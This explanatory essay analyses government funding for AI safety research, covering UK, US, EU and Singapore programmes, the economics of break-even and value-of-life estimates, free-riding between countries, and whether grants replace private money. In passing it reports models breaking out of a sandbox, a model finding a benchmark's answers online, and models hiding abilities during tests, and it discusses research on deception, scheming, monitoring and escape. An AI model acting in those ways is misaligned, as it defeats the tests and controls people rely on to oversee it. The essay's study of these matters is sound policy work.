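The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before their release. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the 2025 spending plans gave the institute £240 million, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports another £120 million in the October 2026 Budget. AI companies run their own tests, but nobody but the government would pay to check whether they do so honestly. A private rival would also struggle to get the same priority access to leading models.

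The extra £120 million doesn't have to achieve much to pass the test. Suppose that 80% of it pays for work nobody else would do, that AI companies gain 20p from each additional pound, and that raising each pound of public money costs the economy an extra 30p. The spending would then break even if outsiders gained about £113 million. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.9 billion, so a 6% chance of preventing one attack of that size would be enough.

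Whether testing prevents attacks depends on who learns the results. The institute published its findings on the open-weight model Kimi K3, which it could test without anyone's permission. To test unreleased commercial models, it relies on companies to grant access voluntarily, which gives it a reason to be discreet about what it finds. If only the company learns of a finding, the public benefits only as far as the company acts on it.

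### Early warning and flaw finding

The same Budget sets aside £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab that will look for biological threats and track their spread, Hürriyet Daily News reports. No company could charge the people saved by early warning of an outbreak, because they never learn that it saved them. The external benefit is therefore large and almost entirely unpaid. However, a warning does little good unless laboratories, vaccine makers and hospitals can respond to it. Although everyone gains from hearing about an outbreak, the programme should keep some of its results secret, because a list of the pathogens its detectors miss would mainly help an attacker.

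The Budget also funds AI tools that find security flaws in critical infrastructure. These tools are a good purchase if the money also covers repairs. Otherwise their value is doubtful, because a small water company may be no better able than volunteer maintainers to act on a large number of reports.

### Shares in national champions

Sovereign AI is larger than the institute's two settlements combined but has a much weaker claim to subsidy. Its purpose in the 2025 plans was to support "national AI champions". The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* describes it as a £500 million venture fund, whose first stake was in Callosum, an AI infrastructure company. It has since launched a *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

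Because the government receives shares, the programme's cost is whatever the fund loses. If it buys a £10 million stake that turns out to be worth £8 million, taxpayers have lost £2 million. But a company that is likely to repay its investors can usually find private ones. The fund will therefore tend either to buy stakes that others would have bought, which adds little, or to lose money. It does better if officials can spot good companies that private investors overlook, though that is hard.

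Some of its companies may produce external benefits. A domestic supplier makes public services less dependent on foreign suppliers, and a tool that shortens hospital waiting lists helps patients. In the second case the health service is the customer, so it can buy the tool if it works.

### What it means when AI companies chip in

The Alignment Project pays outside researchers to work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the fund at £27 million and its first round at 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support it, along with charities and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000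 to £1 million, and the average is about £450,000. Recipients can also get computing power and advice from the institute's researchers.

The companies' contributions show that they expect to gain something, if only goodwill, which makes sense because a model that follows instructions is easier to sell. But OpenAI's £5.6 million gift doesn't show that it would have paid for all 60 projects. Every AI company can use a published method, so each has reason to pay only for the part it values itself.

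The effect on additionality depends on what the companies would otherwise have done with the money. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments put in £15 million and private donors £12 million.

- If the donors would have spent their £12 million on similar research anyway, the fund adds exactly the public £15 million, and a is 1.
- If the public money persuaded them to give half of their £12 million, total spending rises by £21 million, and a is 1.4.
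- If the donors would have spent not only the £12 million but another £5 million on work that the fund now covers, spending rises by only £10 million, and a is 0.67.

A grant's topic suggests whether it replaces company work. A grant for making models more helpful probably does, while one for studying how different companies' agents interact probably does not, since the companies have published almost nothing on that.

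Corporate money may also make researchers less independent. OpenAI's vice president of research said that the hardest problems need independent teams, but researchers who hope for another grant or depend on a donor's computing credits may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings about the donor's model. This risk seems tolerable for research on general methods, particularly when most of the advisory board members are academics. It would not be tolerable if the same fund paid people to evaluate the donors' products.

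Two features of the project weaken its case for public funding. It offers recipients private venture capital to commercialise their results, but once a result can be sold, customers should pay for its development. The project may also lack continuity, which would make professors slow to hire people for a first grant because they could not count on a second. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer, but the institute says on its page that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

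### Proofs for power grids

Out-Law News, a law firm's news service, reports that the 2025 plans gave at least £1 billion to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research. In 2024 ARIA launched Safeguarded AI with a budget of £59 million. The programme aims to describe mathematically both a system, such as a power grid, and what counts as running it safely. An AI would then propose how to run the grid, and operators would accept the proposal only if it came with a proof that the grid would stay within safe limits.

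A grid operator would profit from better control and might pay for part of this work. But no operator would pay to develop a general mathematical language for describing grids, clinical trials and much else, or the free tools for checking proofs written in it. These are shared goods for which only the best version matters, so public funding suits them. Since the programme began, AI companies have paid to make their own systems good at writing proofs, so the remaining money will add more if it goes to mathematical models and specifications than to teaching AI systems to write proofs.

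### AI Forge

In June 2026 DARPA and the US National Science Foundation announced AI Forge, a programme of university research on making AI dependable for national security. *AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for applicants, justifies the programme as additional to private funding, arguing that industry underfunds these problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff".

The guide sets out 15 challenges, five each in interpretability, control and robustness against attack. The argument fits some of them well. One is to find out, without seeing inside the model, why an AI system failed after a long series of steps. A company can look inside its own model, so the people who most need such a method are customers, accident investigators and courts. Another is to agree on common measures of robustness, which sellers have little reason to provide even though every buyer could use them.

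The argument applies poorly to other challenges. One is to build better sandboxes, the sealed environments in which an agent can act without reaching anything else. Every seller of agents needs these, and OpenAI, whose models broke out of one in July, needs them more than most. The military has special requirements, such as stopping an agent from carrying secrets from one classification level to another. But the Department of War has a large budget, and it could create the missing payoff by offering to buy a sandbox that meets the requirement.

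Eight leading AI companies helped choose the challenges at a workshop in January. They know best which problems they are neglecting, but they also gain if taxpayers fund work on their own lists. DARPA's web page for *AI Forge* offers companies the chance to help shape "the verification infrastructure" for future systems, which means giving them a say in the tests they will later have to pass. DARPA also hopes the early research will make the problems less risky, so that companies invest in them. If they do, the subsidy should end and the public money can go to something else.

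DARPA's guide doesn't include a total funding figure. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, reports funding of $750,000 to $3 million per project. DARPA revises the challenges every six months, and GovSignals' application site, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, now lists nine, down from 15. Funding one project per challenge would cost between $6.75 million and $27 million.

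The guide also has no rule on publishing results. NSF calls the research "precompetitive", meaning that it comes before the stage at which companies compete. In its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA calls it "fundamental", which a 1985 US directive defines as research whose results are ordinarily published and shared. That label suggests that results will be published, but a grant contract can still require approval before publication. Much of the programme's external benefit depends on the contract terms, because secret results would help military users but not a hospital with the same problem.

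### The American standards centre

The closest American counterpart to Britain's institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI tests AI systems for abilities that threaten national security, helps write voluntary standards and assesses foreign models. It has published some of these assessments, including one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026.

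Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* reports that Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research in fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million for the centre. In October, Britain increased funding for its own institute by about $161 million, 16 times the centre's maximum, although it may spread the money over several years.

IFP, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the centre's current budget at about $15 million after adding half of a $10 million government loan. It estimates that a minimal version would need $26 million a year and that a centre able to do everything the government has asked of it would need $84 million. The larger sum includes:

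- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards;
- $13.7 million to run tests and follow the field;
- $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and other countries;
- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government.

The remaining $32 million or so covers computing, contractors and support staff.

IFP assigns few people to tests of general ability because companies already do those well. This is the right choice for a public budget, since additionality there is low. IFP seems too optimistic about upkeep, though. It expects a finished set of tests to last many years without major updates, but Kimi K3 has already found a benchmark's answers online.

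One of the centre's tasks fails the externality test outright. NIST says the centre will guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". American companies would gain from this, and they can afford to argue their own case. If the regulation protects people abroad, preventing it would also cause external harm.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to make the centre permanent and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That is less than IFP's minimal version needs. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the centre needs. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress still has to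 vote for the money each year. The president has requested $27 million for 2027. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that science budgets for that year remain unsettled and that the current stopgap funding expires on December 11.

The committee also approved bills on tracing the origins of digital content and tracking flaws in AI systems. Both would fund shared resources that no company has much reason to build. They would suit a small budget because one good standard can serve every company.

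The U.S. has pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research (Kovac, 2026), 500 times the centre's appropriation. Research has spillovers, so this may well be a good use of money. But a government that relies on AI for its science also has a greater need for someone who can check what the AI does.

### Prizes that Congress has not funded

The U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* would have the Department of Homeland Security run at least one prize competition for interpretability and one for robustness. Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in December 2025. AIP's legislative tracker page for the bill lists no action since then. After the Hugging Face incident in July, ARI urged Congress to pass it.

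The bill would authorise a total of $10 million over five years, including the cost of running the competitions. The AI Cyber Challenge offered almost three times as much in prizes alone. The bill also lacks that contest's best feature, the requirement that winners release their systems. Judges would have to consider whether an entry advances "broadly applicable principles", but a winner could apparently keep the details private.

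Prizes suit robustness fairly well, because testers can attack an entry and count how often they succeed. Interpretability is harder to judge because, as DARPA's guide warns, a fluent explanation may not reflect what the system did. Grants are probably better for interpretability until researchers agree on how to check an explanation.

### Europe and Singapore

In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office sought contractors for about €9 million of technical help with testing models for abilities such as helping to build weapons, attacking computer systems, manipulating people and escaping human control. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess these risks themselves, so the office needs to be able to verify their assessments. Developers won't voluntarily pay for that work, but €9 million is a small budget for checking some of the richest companies in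 the world.

Singapore put S$50 million into its Digital Trust Centre in 2022 and made it the country's AI safety institute in 2024. It also released AI Verify, a set of testing tools that anyone can use and modify, so companies elsewhere benefit without paying. The country's tax deduction for buying AI, by contrast, costs the state an extra 51 cents per dollar spent. If about 2,000 companies each claimed the full S$50,000 of spending, the deduction would cost as much in one year as the centre received, and most of the benefit would go to those companies.

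### What specialists would fund

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, provide an outside check on these choices. They listed 105 areas of research on making AI reliable and secure, and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Fifty-three did so, between December 2024 and March 2025. For each area the respondents said, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with two statements:

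- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a promise score out of 25. The table shows the five highest scores and three areas that respondents considered important but out of reach for $10 million.

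| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
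| Protecting the key files that make up a model | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 |
| Securing the supply chain of software and data | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 |
| Controlling access to AI systems | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

The British and American institutes concentrate on weapons and hacking, which respondents ranked second and fifth, so governments and specialists largely agree on these priorities. They agree less about systems in which many agents interact. Three of the 15 most promising areas concern such systems. Companies neglect them, so public money would probably add a lot. AI Forge's original list included a challenge on protecting groups of agents from sabotage, but the subject does not appear in any of its nine current headings.

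The exact ranking is not very reliable. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have fallen to third. Respondents rated their own fields anonymously, so nobody can check whether they favoured their own work. Agent monitoring, with nine ratings, is a safer choice than the areas ranked above it.

The promise score also leaves out two parts of the externality test, harm and what companies would do anyway. One respondent worried that research on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would also help companies create them. O'Brien and colleagues give a reason to expect too little private work on detecting abilities that a model hides during tests. Developers may prefer a model to look less capable than it is if that helps them satisfy regulators. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden abilities, more than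 any other area, and its promise score was 18.59, close to the top.

Additionality matters even more in areas where progress is difficult. O'Brien and colleagues list nine areas where importance most exceeds tractability, and most concern security, such as preventing model theft. Companies will pay for much of this protection themselves because a stolen model is a serious loss to its owner. They will still spend too little, because a thief could also use the model against other people. A legal standard for protecting the most dangerous models would fix that at far less public cost than a grant.

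The other group concerns understanding models better, including how they reason and how to elicit the knowledge they contain. No product depends on getting answers soon, so companies have less reason to pay for this research, and respondents doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. The Alignment Project's largest grant is £1 million and AI Forge's is $3 million. Small grants can test many ideas, but they can't support work that needs a large team and several years of steady funding. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years, mainly for security. On the externality test, long-term research on how models work has a stronger claim to that money than security does.

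## How much public money could be justified, and from which countries?

Government grants and budgets for AI safety now range from tens of thousands of pounds to a few hundred million. To decide whether billions would be justified, a government needs to know how much harm the money would prevent, and nobody has a good estimate. Governments can work around this in two ways. They can calculate how much good a programme would have to do to justify its cost, or they can start from what people already pay to lower their own risk of death.

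### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis calculates how much harm a programme must prevent to repay its cost. It starts with the expected loss, which is $1 trillion for a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. A $10 billion programme pays for itself if it cuts that loss by 1%, either by lowering the chance from 10% to 9.9% or by making the disaster 1% less costly.

The table shows the share of the expected loss that two programmes would each have to prevent. The smaller is a real proposal from New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank, for the federal government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI for safety-critical uses. Neuro-symbolic AI combines trained models with explicit logical rules.

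| Expected loss | $1.5 billion programme | $10 billion programme |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 15% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 1.5% | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 0.15% | 1% |
| $34 trillion | 0.004% | 0.03% |

The last row is the loss from a 1% chance that everyone in the United States dies, at $10 million a life.

In October 2025 the research institute RAND published a report on when preventing or preparing for AI disasters would be worth the cost. RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026) applies break-even analysis to a whole national research programme to examine whether it could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. A range of assumptions suits the question better than a single forecast, because the required reduction in the table falls by a factor of 3,400 from the top row to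 the bottom.

Ordinary accidents alone might justify a large programme. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on an earlier study that used cyberattacks, accidents and natural disasters to describe plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. Jackson expects many such incidents, because complex and tightly linked systems produce accidents however good their safety devices are. If they cost the United States $20 billion a year, the loss over ten years would be $200 billion, and a $10 billion programme would have to avert 5% of it, through either prevention or faster recovery. That is a demanding target for research but not an absurd one.

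There is no such record for the worst disasters. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should require the same for the most severe AI risks. Published prices would be a better starting point than one official's guess. But insurers have no more experience of AI catastrophes than anyone else, and little reason to price damage so great that no insurer could pay for it.

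If raising each dollar costs the economy another 30 cents, the $10 billion programme must prevent $13 billion of harm, or $1.30 for each dollar spent. The externality test changes this threshold if half the money only replaces what companies would have spent. The programme then buys $5 billion of new work, which must prevent $8 billion of harm to cover its own cost and the $3 billion cost of raising the full $10 billion. That raises the threshold to $1.60 for each dollar of new work.

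A low break-even threshold is not evidence that a programme will reach it. When the expected loss is $34 trillion, almost any project that claims to reduce extinction risk could pass, even one that achieves nothing. Ten programmes also cannot each be credited with preventing the same disaster. Break-even analysis is therefore better for rejecting programmes, such as one that would have to prevent half of all AI accidents to break even, than for choosing among those that pass.

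### What people pay to avoid dying

If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. American agencies use values of about this size when they write safety rules.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), by a Stanford economist, applies the same reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or close to 6% of GDP. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

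The 6% is a ceiling, because it assumes that the money removes the whole risk. In Jones's model, society divides its income between consumption and work that reduces the risk. It should keep adding to that work until the last dollar buys a reduction in risk worth exactly a dollar. If s is the share of income it spends this way, the condition is

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their annual consumption. Jones starts with rough values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v ($10 million divided by consumption of $56,000 a year), which imply that society should spend about 1.8% of GDP to reduce the risk.

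The full model also assumes that each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before, and that some risk remains however much society spends. In the baseline case, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. Its last column comes from a separate calculation.

| Assumption | Baseline | Alternatives | Jones's best share of GDP | Return on the first dollar, in consistent units |
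|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without any spending | 1% | 0.5% or 2% | 8.3% or 23.2% | $0.21 or $0.85 |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20% or 80% | 5.9% or 20.8% | $0.17 or $0.68 |
| Share of that removable risk which one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 20% or 80% | 7.2% or 12.5% | $0.14 or $0.98 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million or $15 million | 8.3% or 20.2% | $0.21 or $0.63 |
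| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 or 20 | 16.9% or 10.2% | $0.52 or $0.26 |
| Future generations that count | 0 | 1 | 29.5% | $1.55 |

Counting one future generation raises the best spending share most, and assuming that spending can remove less of the risk lowers it most. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing most of the inputs at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly runs that combined a low risk with ineffective spending.

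### A problem with the units

The shares of GDP that Jones finds optimal to spend are too high by the paper's own figures. In the baseline case, removing all the removable risk is worth 0.6 of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years removes two thirds of that risk, a benefit worth 0.4 of a year's GDP, but costs about 1.6 years' GDP, four times as much.

The mismatch seems to come from the length of the model's periods. The model counts spending over a ten-year period but compares the value of life with a single year's consumption. Over ten years, v should be about 18, not 180. With both sides in the same units, the first dollar of baseline spending returns 42 cents, so the best amount is zero. Among the alternatives in the table, only counting a future generation makes the first dollar worth spending. Some spending would still be justified in roughly one in six of the simulations.

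The corrected model still supports spending 8.3% of GDP on safety research if the risk of extinction is 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

The baseline's weakest assumption is about how much the early spending achieves. It supposes that a full year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, would remove half of the removable risk, with returns declining smoothly as spending rises. On that curve, the first $10 billion lowers the chance of extinction by about one in a million, but it would need to lower it by three in a million to pay for itself in American lives alone. A small field usually has some cheap and useful work left to do, however, such as writing a test that nobody has written, so its first $10 billion could achieve far more than an average $10 billion out of the $29 trillion.

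The justified amount depends heavily on how much spending reduces the risk. With v at 18 and the risk at 1%, Jones's formula gives about $52 billion a year for the United States if a 1% rise in spending cuts the risk by 0.01%, as Jones supposes. If the cut is a tenth as large, the amount falls to about $5 billion, and if it is a hundredth as large, to about $500 million. If research cannot reduce the risk at all, the amount is zero, however great the danger. These totals include what companies spend for their own reasons, so public money needs to cover only the rest.

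Philosophers also argue for large sums on the basis of longtermism, which gives great weight to people who might live in the far future. Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot use this argument, because it would justify reducing the risk of extinction even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They hold that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The corrected figures are consistent with that view for AI only if the risk is well above 1% or the first few billion dollars reduce that risk much more than Jones's curve implies.

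### Should a third of AI research money go to safety?

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers proposed a simpler rule in "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress". They called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

*Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, so a third would be $1.1 billion a year. Private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, and a third of that is about $36 billion, although much private investment pays for things other than research.

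Actual shares are much lower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* finds that robustness received about 6% of the US National Science Foundation's AI grants, privacy about 5%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. The total of 15% is less than half the proposed share, and it includes topics such as privacy that do little against the worst dangers.

Estimates of global spending are even less reliable. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about Jones's paper, puts the world total for 2024 at just over $100 million. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) That figure can hardly include everything AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and it is out of date, since Britain's October 2026 increase for its AI Security Institute alone is larger. The post concludes that the United States alone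 should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times the global total. With the units corrected, Jones's model no longer supports a gap of that size at a 1% risk. A gap of 50 times is much easier to defend, because it requires only that a 1% rise in spending cut the risk by 0.001%.

The case for more public funding is less controversial than the amount. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the latest edition of a statement that grew out of an international conference of AI scientists, finds that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety efforts and calls for more public and private money.

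Anyone can check whether public funders meet a target of one third. But the target ties safety spending to the size of the AI budget rather than to the danger, so a government that doubled its spending on AI for weather forecasting would also have to spend more on safety. It also rewards relabelling, since a company could count all of its training on human feedback as safety spending.

For companies, the source of the extra resources matters as well as the amount. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. In the model, a regulator tries to lower the total risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers can lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. Taking computing power from capability research gives safety researchers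 more time before each new capability arrives, but it also delays the better services customers would eventually get.

If finishing the development of advanced AI would improve those services enough, taking computing power from customers alone sacrifices less. Otherwise the regulator should draw on capability research too. In Gan's main case, early safety work using computing power taken from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Both starting points are assumptions, so the results are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting risk. They favour early spending, which a fixed share would not ensure. Gan also finds that little is lost by promising a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the research also advances capabilities.

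### Why governments leave research to one another

A safety method published in one country protects people in every country, so each government has a reason to let others pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) discusses this free-riding and compares AI safety with climate change and global health.

Suppose a $10 billion programme would cut the world's expected losses from AI by $30 billion, and that countries bear those losses roughly in proportion to the size of their economies. The United States would gain about $7.5 billion, the European Union and China $5 billion each, and Britain $0.9 billion. The world would gain three times what the programme costs, but no government would pay for it alone.

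The United States and the EU could pay for it together. If they split the cost in proportion to their benefits, the United States would pay $6 billion and the EU $4 billion, and each would gain more than it paid. China would gain $5 billion without paying anything. If China joined, it would pay about $2.9 billion and its net gain would fall to $2.1 billion, so it does better by staying out as long as the others go ahead.

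Official guidance can strengthen the temptation. A British department that counts only benefits to UK residents would ignore about 97% of this programme's value.

Free-riding is a smaller obstacle for the worst risks, because a single large country has so much to lose. The three-in-a-million threshold for a $10 billion programme counts only American lives, so if the programme could meet it, the United States would have reason to pay the full cost, even if other countries benefited without contributing. Free-riding would still affect how much more the world spends beyond that point.

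### How AI safety compares with climate and health

AI safety research resembles vaccine research in that one good result can serve everybody (the best-shot case). A country with a few excellent laboratories, such as Britain or Singapore, can therefore make a real difference by itself. Cutting carbon emissions is different, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from and each country's cuts add to the total. Even a large country can solve only part of that problem, and a small one can do almost nothing alone.

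Other parts of AI safety are more like wiping out a disease. During the smallpox campaign, rich countries helped to pay for vaccination in poor ones, because the virus could return from any place where it survived. Once it was gone, every country could stop vaccinating. Similarly, an open-weight model without safeguards can do harm far from its developer, so countries with strong safeguards may have good reason to pay for evaluation or training elsewhere. The comparison fails in one respect, because many governments want powerful AI models of their own, while none wanted to keep smallpox circulating.

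*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also questions the label, with good reason. By definition, a secret method is not a public good, and neither is work that sellers can charge for. Governments also disagree about what counts as harm. A filter that one state considers a safeguard against dangerous rumours may look like censorship elsewhere, and taxpayers there have no reason to pay for it.

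The label could also make access look easier than it is. A free tool protects people only after someone installs it, so a donor that wants to protect people in poor countries has to budget for installation and support as well as research.

### Which countries should pay?

Shared funding is most likely to work for research that gives no country an advantage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares such work to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards. The 2026 edition lists research directions that matter across the whole field, including shared incident reporting and secure facilities where outsiders can test models. Rival governments could pay for these jointly, since an opponent would learn very little about how to build a better model from a warning about a faulty testing environment.

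Joint funding will not solve the harder problem of stopping the race to build more capable systems, because a government can fund safety research generously and still take part in the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND report, uses a simple model to suggest that countries will have an incentive to speed up until they can coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the global risks. Companies face the same pressure. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jones imagines a laboratory reasoning that if it keeps racing, "maybe I'm safer than the other people."

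Public money could make coordination easier, however. The 2026 Singapore statement describes mechanisms built into computer hardware that would let companies, and perhaps states, prove they are keeping their commitments without revealing trade secrets. No country can make much use of such a mechanism alone, because its purpose is to convince others. It is therefore a strong candidate for joint funding, since a government that counted only domestic benefits would have little reason to pay for it.

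Jones also suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, to pay for safety research. This would shift the cost from taxpayers in general to the buyers of AI capacity. A 1% charge on the $109 billion of private investment in 2024 would have raised about $1.1 billion, about a third of the federal government's non-defence AI research budget. A government could adopt such a charge even if it rejected the one-third rule, and the revenue would grow with the industry. Because it would tax a risky activity, it would also avoid some of the cost of raising ordinary taxes.

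A charge in one country might push data centres elsewhere, so it would have to be small or apply in several countries at once. The countries where companies buy the most computing power would contribute the most. This is a reasonable way to divide the cost because these countries host much of the activity that creates the risk and have most of the people who could do the research. Smaller countries without an AI industry could specialise instead of each building a complete institute. One might, for example, test models in its own language and share the results in return for access to the larger institutes' work.

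## Can public money for safety fail or do harm?

A government that has settled how much to spend, and with whom, can still waste the money or make AI more dangerous. Companies may use grants for work they had already planned. Safety research may make AI more capable, and safer products may encourage riskier use. Officials may also back the wrong projects, especially once calling a project "safety" becomes a way to get funding.

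### When public money replaces private money

Grants often go to applicants who would have done well without them, so comparing winners with everyone else makes almost any programme look good. The most convincing studies compare applicants who only just won with those who only just lost.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, applied this idea to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Panels of scientists score the applications, and each institute must fund them in order of rank until its budget runs out. Whether an application lands just above or just below the cutoff is largely luck, so Azoulay and colleagues treated the extra money that luckier research areas received as if it were random. An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 additional patents by private companies, or about one for every two or three grants. They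 counted patents on related subjects whether or not these built on NIH work, so the figure already allows for companies that cut their own research in response. Half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant addressed.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared ranked applicants for US Department of Energy grants to small companies. A first grant, usually about $150,000, roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital, from 10% to 19% in Howell's 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*. It also raised patenting and revenue, and the effects were strongest for companies short of cash. The follow-up grant of $1 million had almost no measurable effect. Howell explains in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for it, and that these were disproportionately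 companies that had raised venture capital.

Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, found that awards from the same federal scheme, the Small Business Innovation Research programme, displaced companies' own research spending. Wallsten's account in *The R&D Boondoggle* covers awards from 1990 to 1992. Among 81 publicly traded companies, each follow-up award of about $500,000 reduced the company's own research spending by about $530,000, so the net addition to research spending was close to zero. The estimate is rough, as the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about $80,000 to $980,000.

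Howell's and Wallsten's findings are consistent if a grant's effect depends on whether the company can raise money elsewhere. Howell also reports signs of displacement among larger companies that win many awards. A grant to a leading AI company probably resembles the awards Wallsten studied, while a grant to a small non-profit or a new company resembles the first-stage grants Howell studied. General research on how models work is most like the research the NIH funds, although AI companies rely less on patents than drug companies do and may use public findings without leaving a record.

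Money can also fail to buy more research when too few people can do it. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee argued that US government research spending had partly gone into higher pay for scientists, so that standard estimates of its effect might be 30% to 50% too high. Experienced AI safety researchers are scarce, and a sudden large budget might mainly move them from one employer to another. Paying to train new researchers would add more research, though slowly.

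But replacing private money isn't always a waste. Howell and others studied researchers at 22 American universities who lost federal funding. They published less, and their chance of being an inventor on a patent doubled, partly because companies provided funding and kept more control over the results. Public money that replaces corporate money can therefore create an external benefit if the findings become public. Grants to companies can also have wide benefits. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* finds that for every patent by the recipients of energy grants, other inventors produced three more. About 40% of these spillovers occurred outside the United States.

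### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) gave an early systematic treatment of capability spillovers, which they called "capabilities externalities", in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. A researcher can raise a model's safety score by changing only its safety, or by making the model more capable in general. Training on users' preferences tends to make the model more capable in general, because users prefer smarter models. Greater ability makes accidents less likely but also makes a model more useful to an attacker. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore wanted researchers to measure general ability alongside safety and to prefer methods that improve only safety.

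Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that the rest of the field will build such models anyway. Their reply also makes the spillover look smaller, because if companies would soon have found the same improvement, safety research just brings it forward. A funder should then count in h only the harm from having the capability a few months early.

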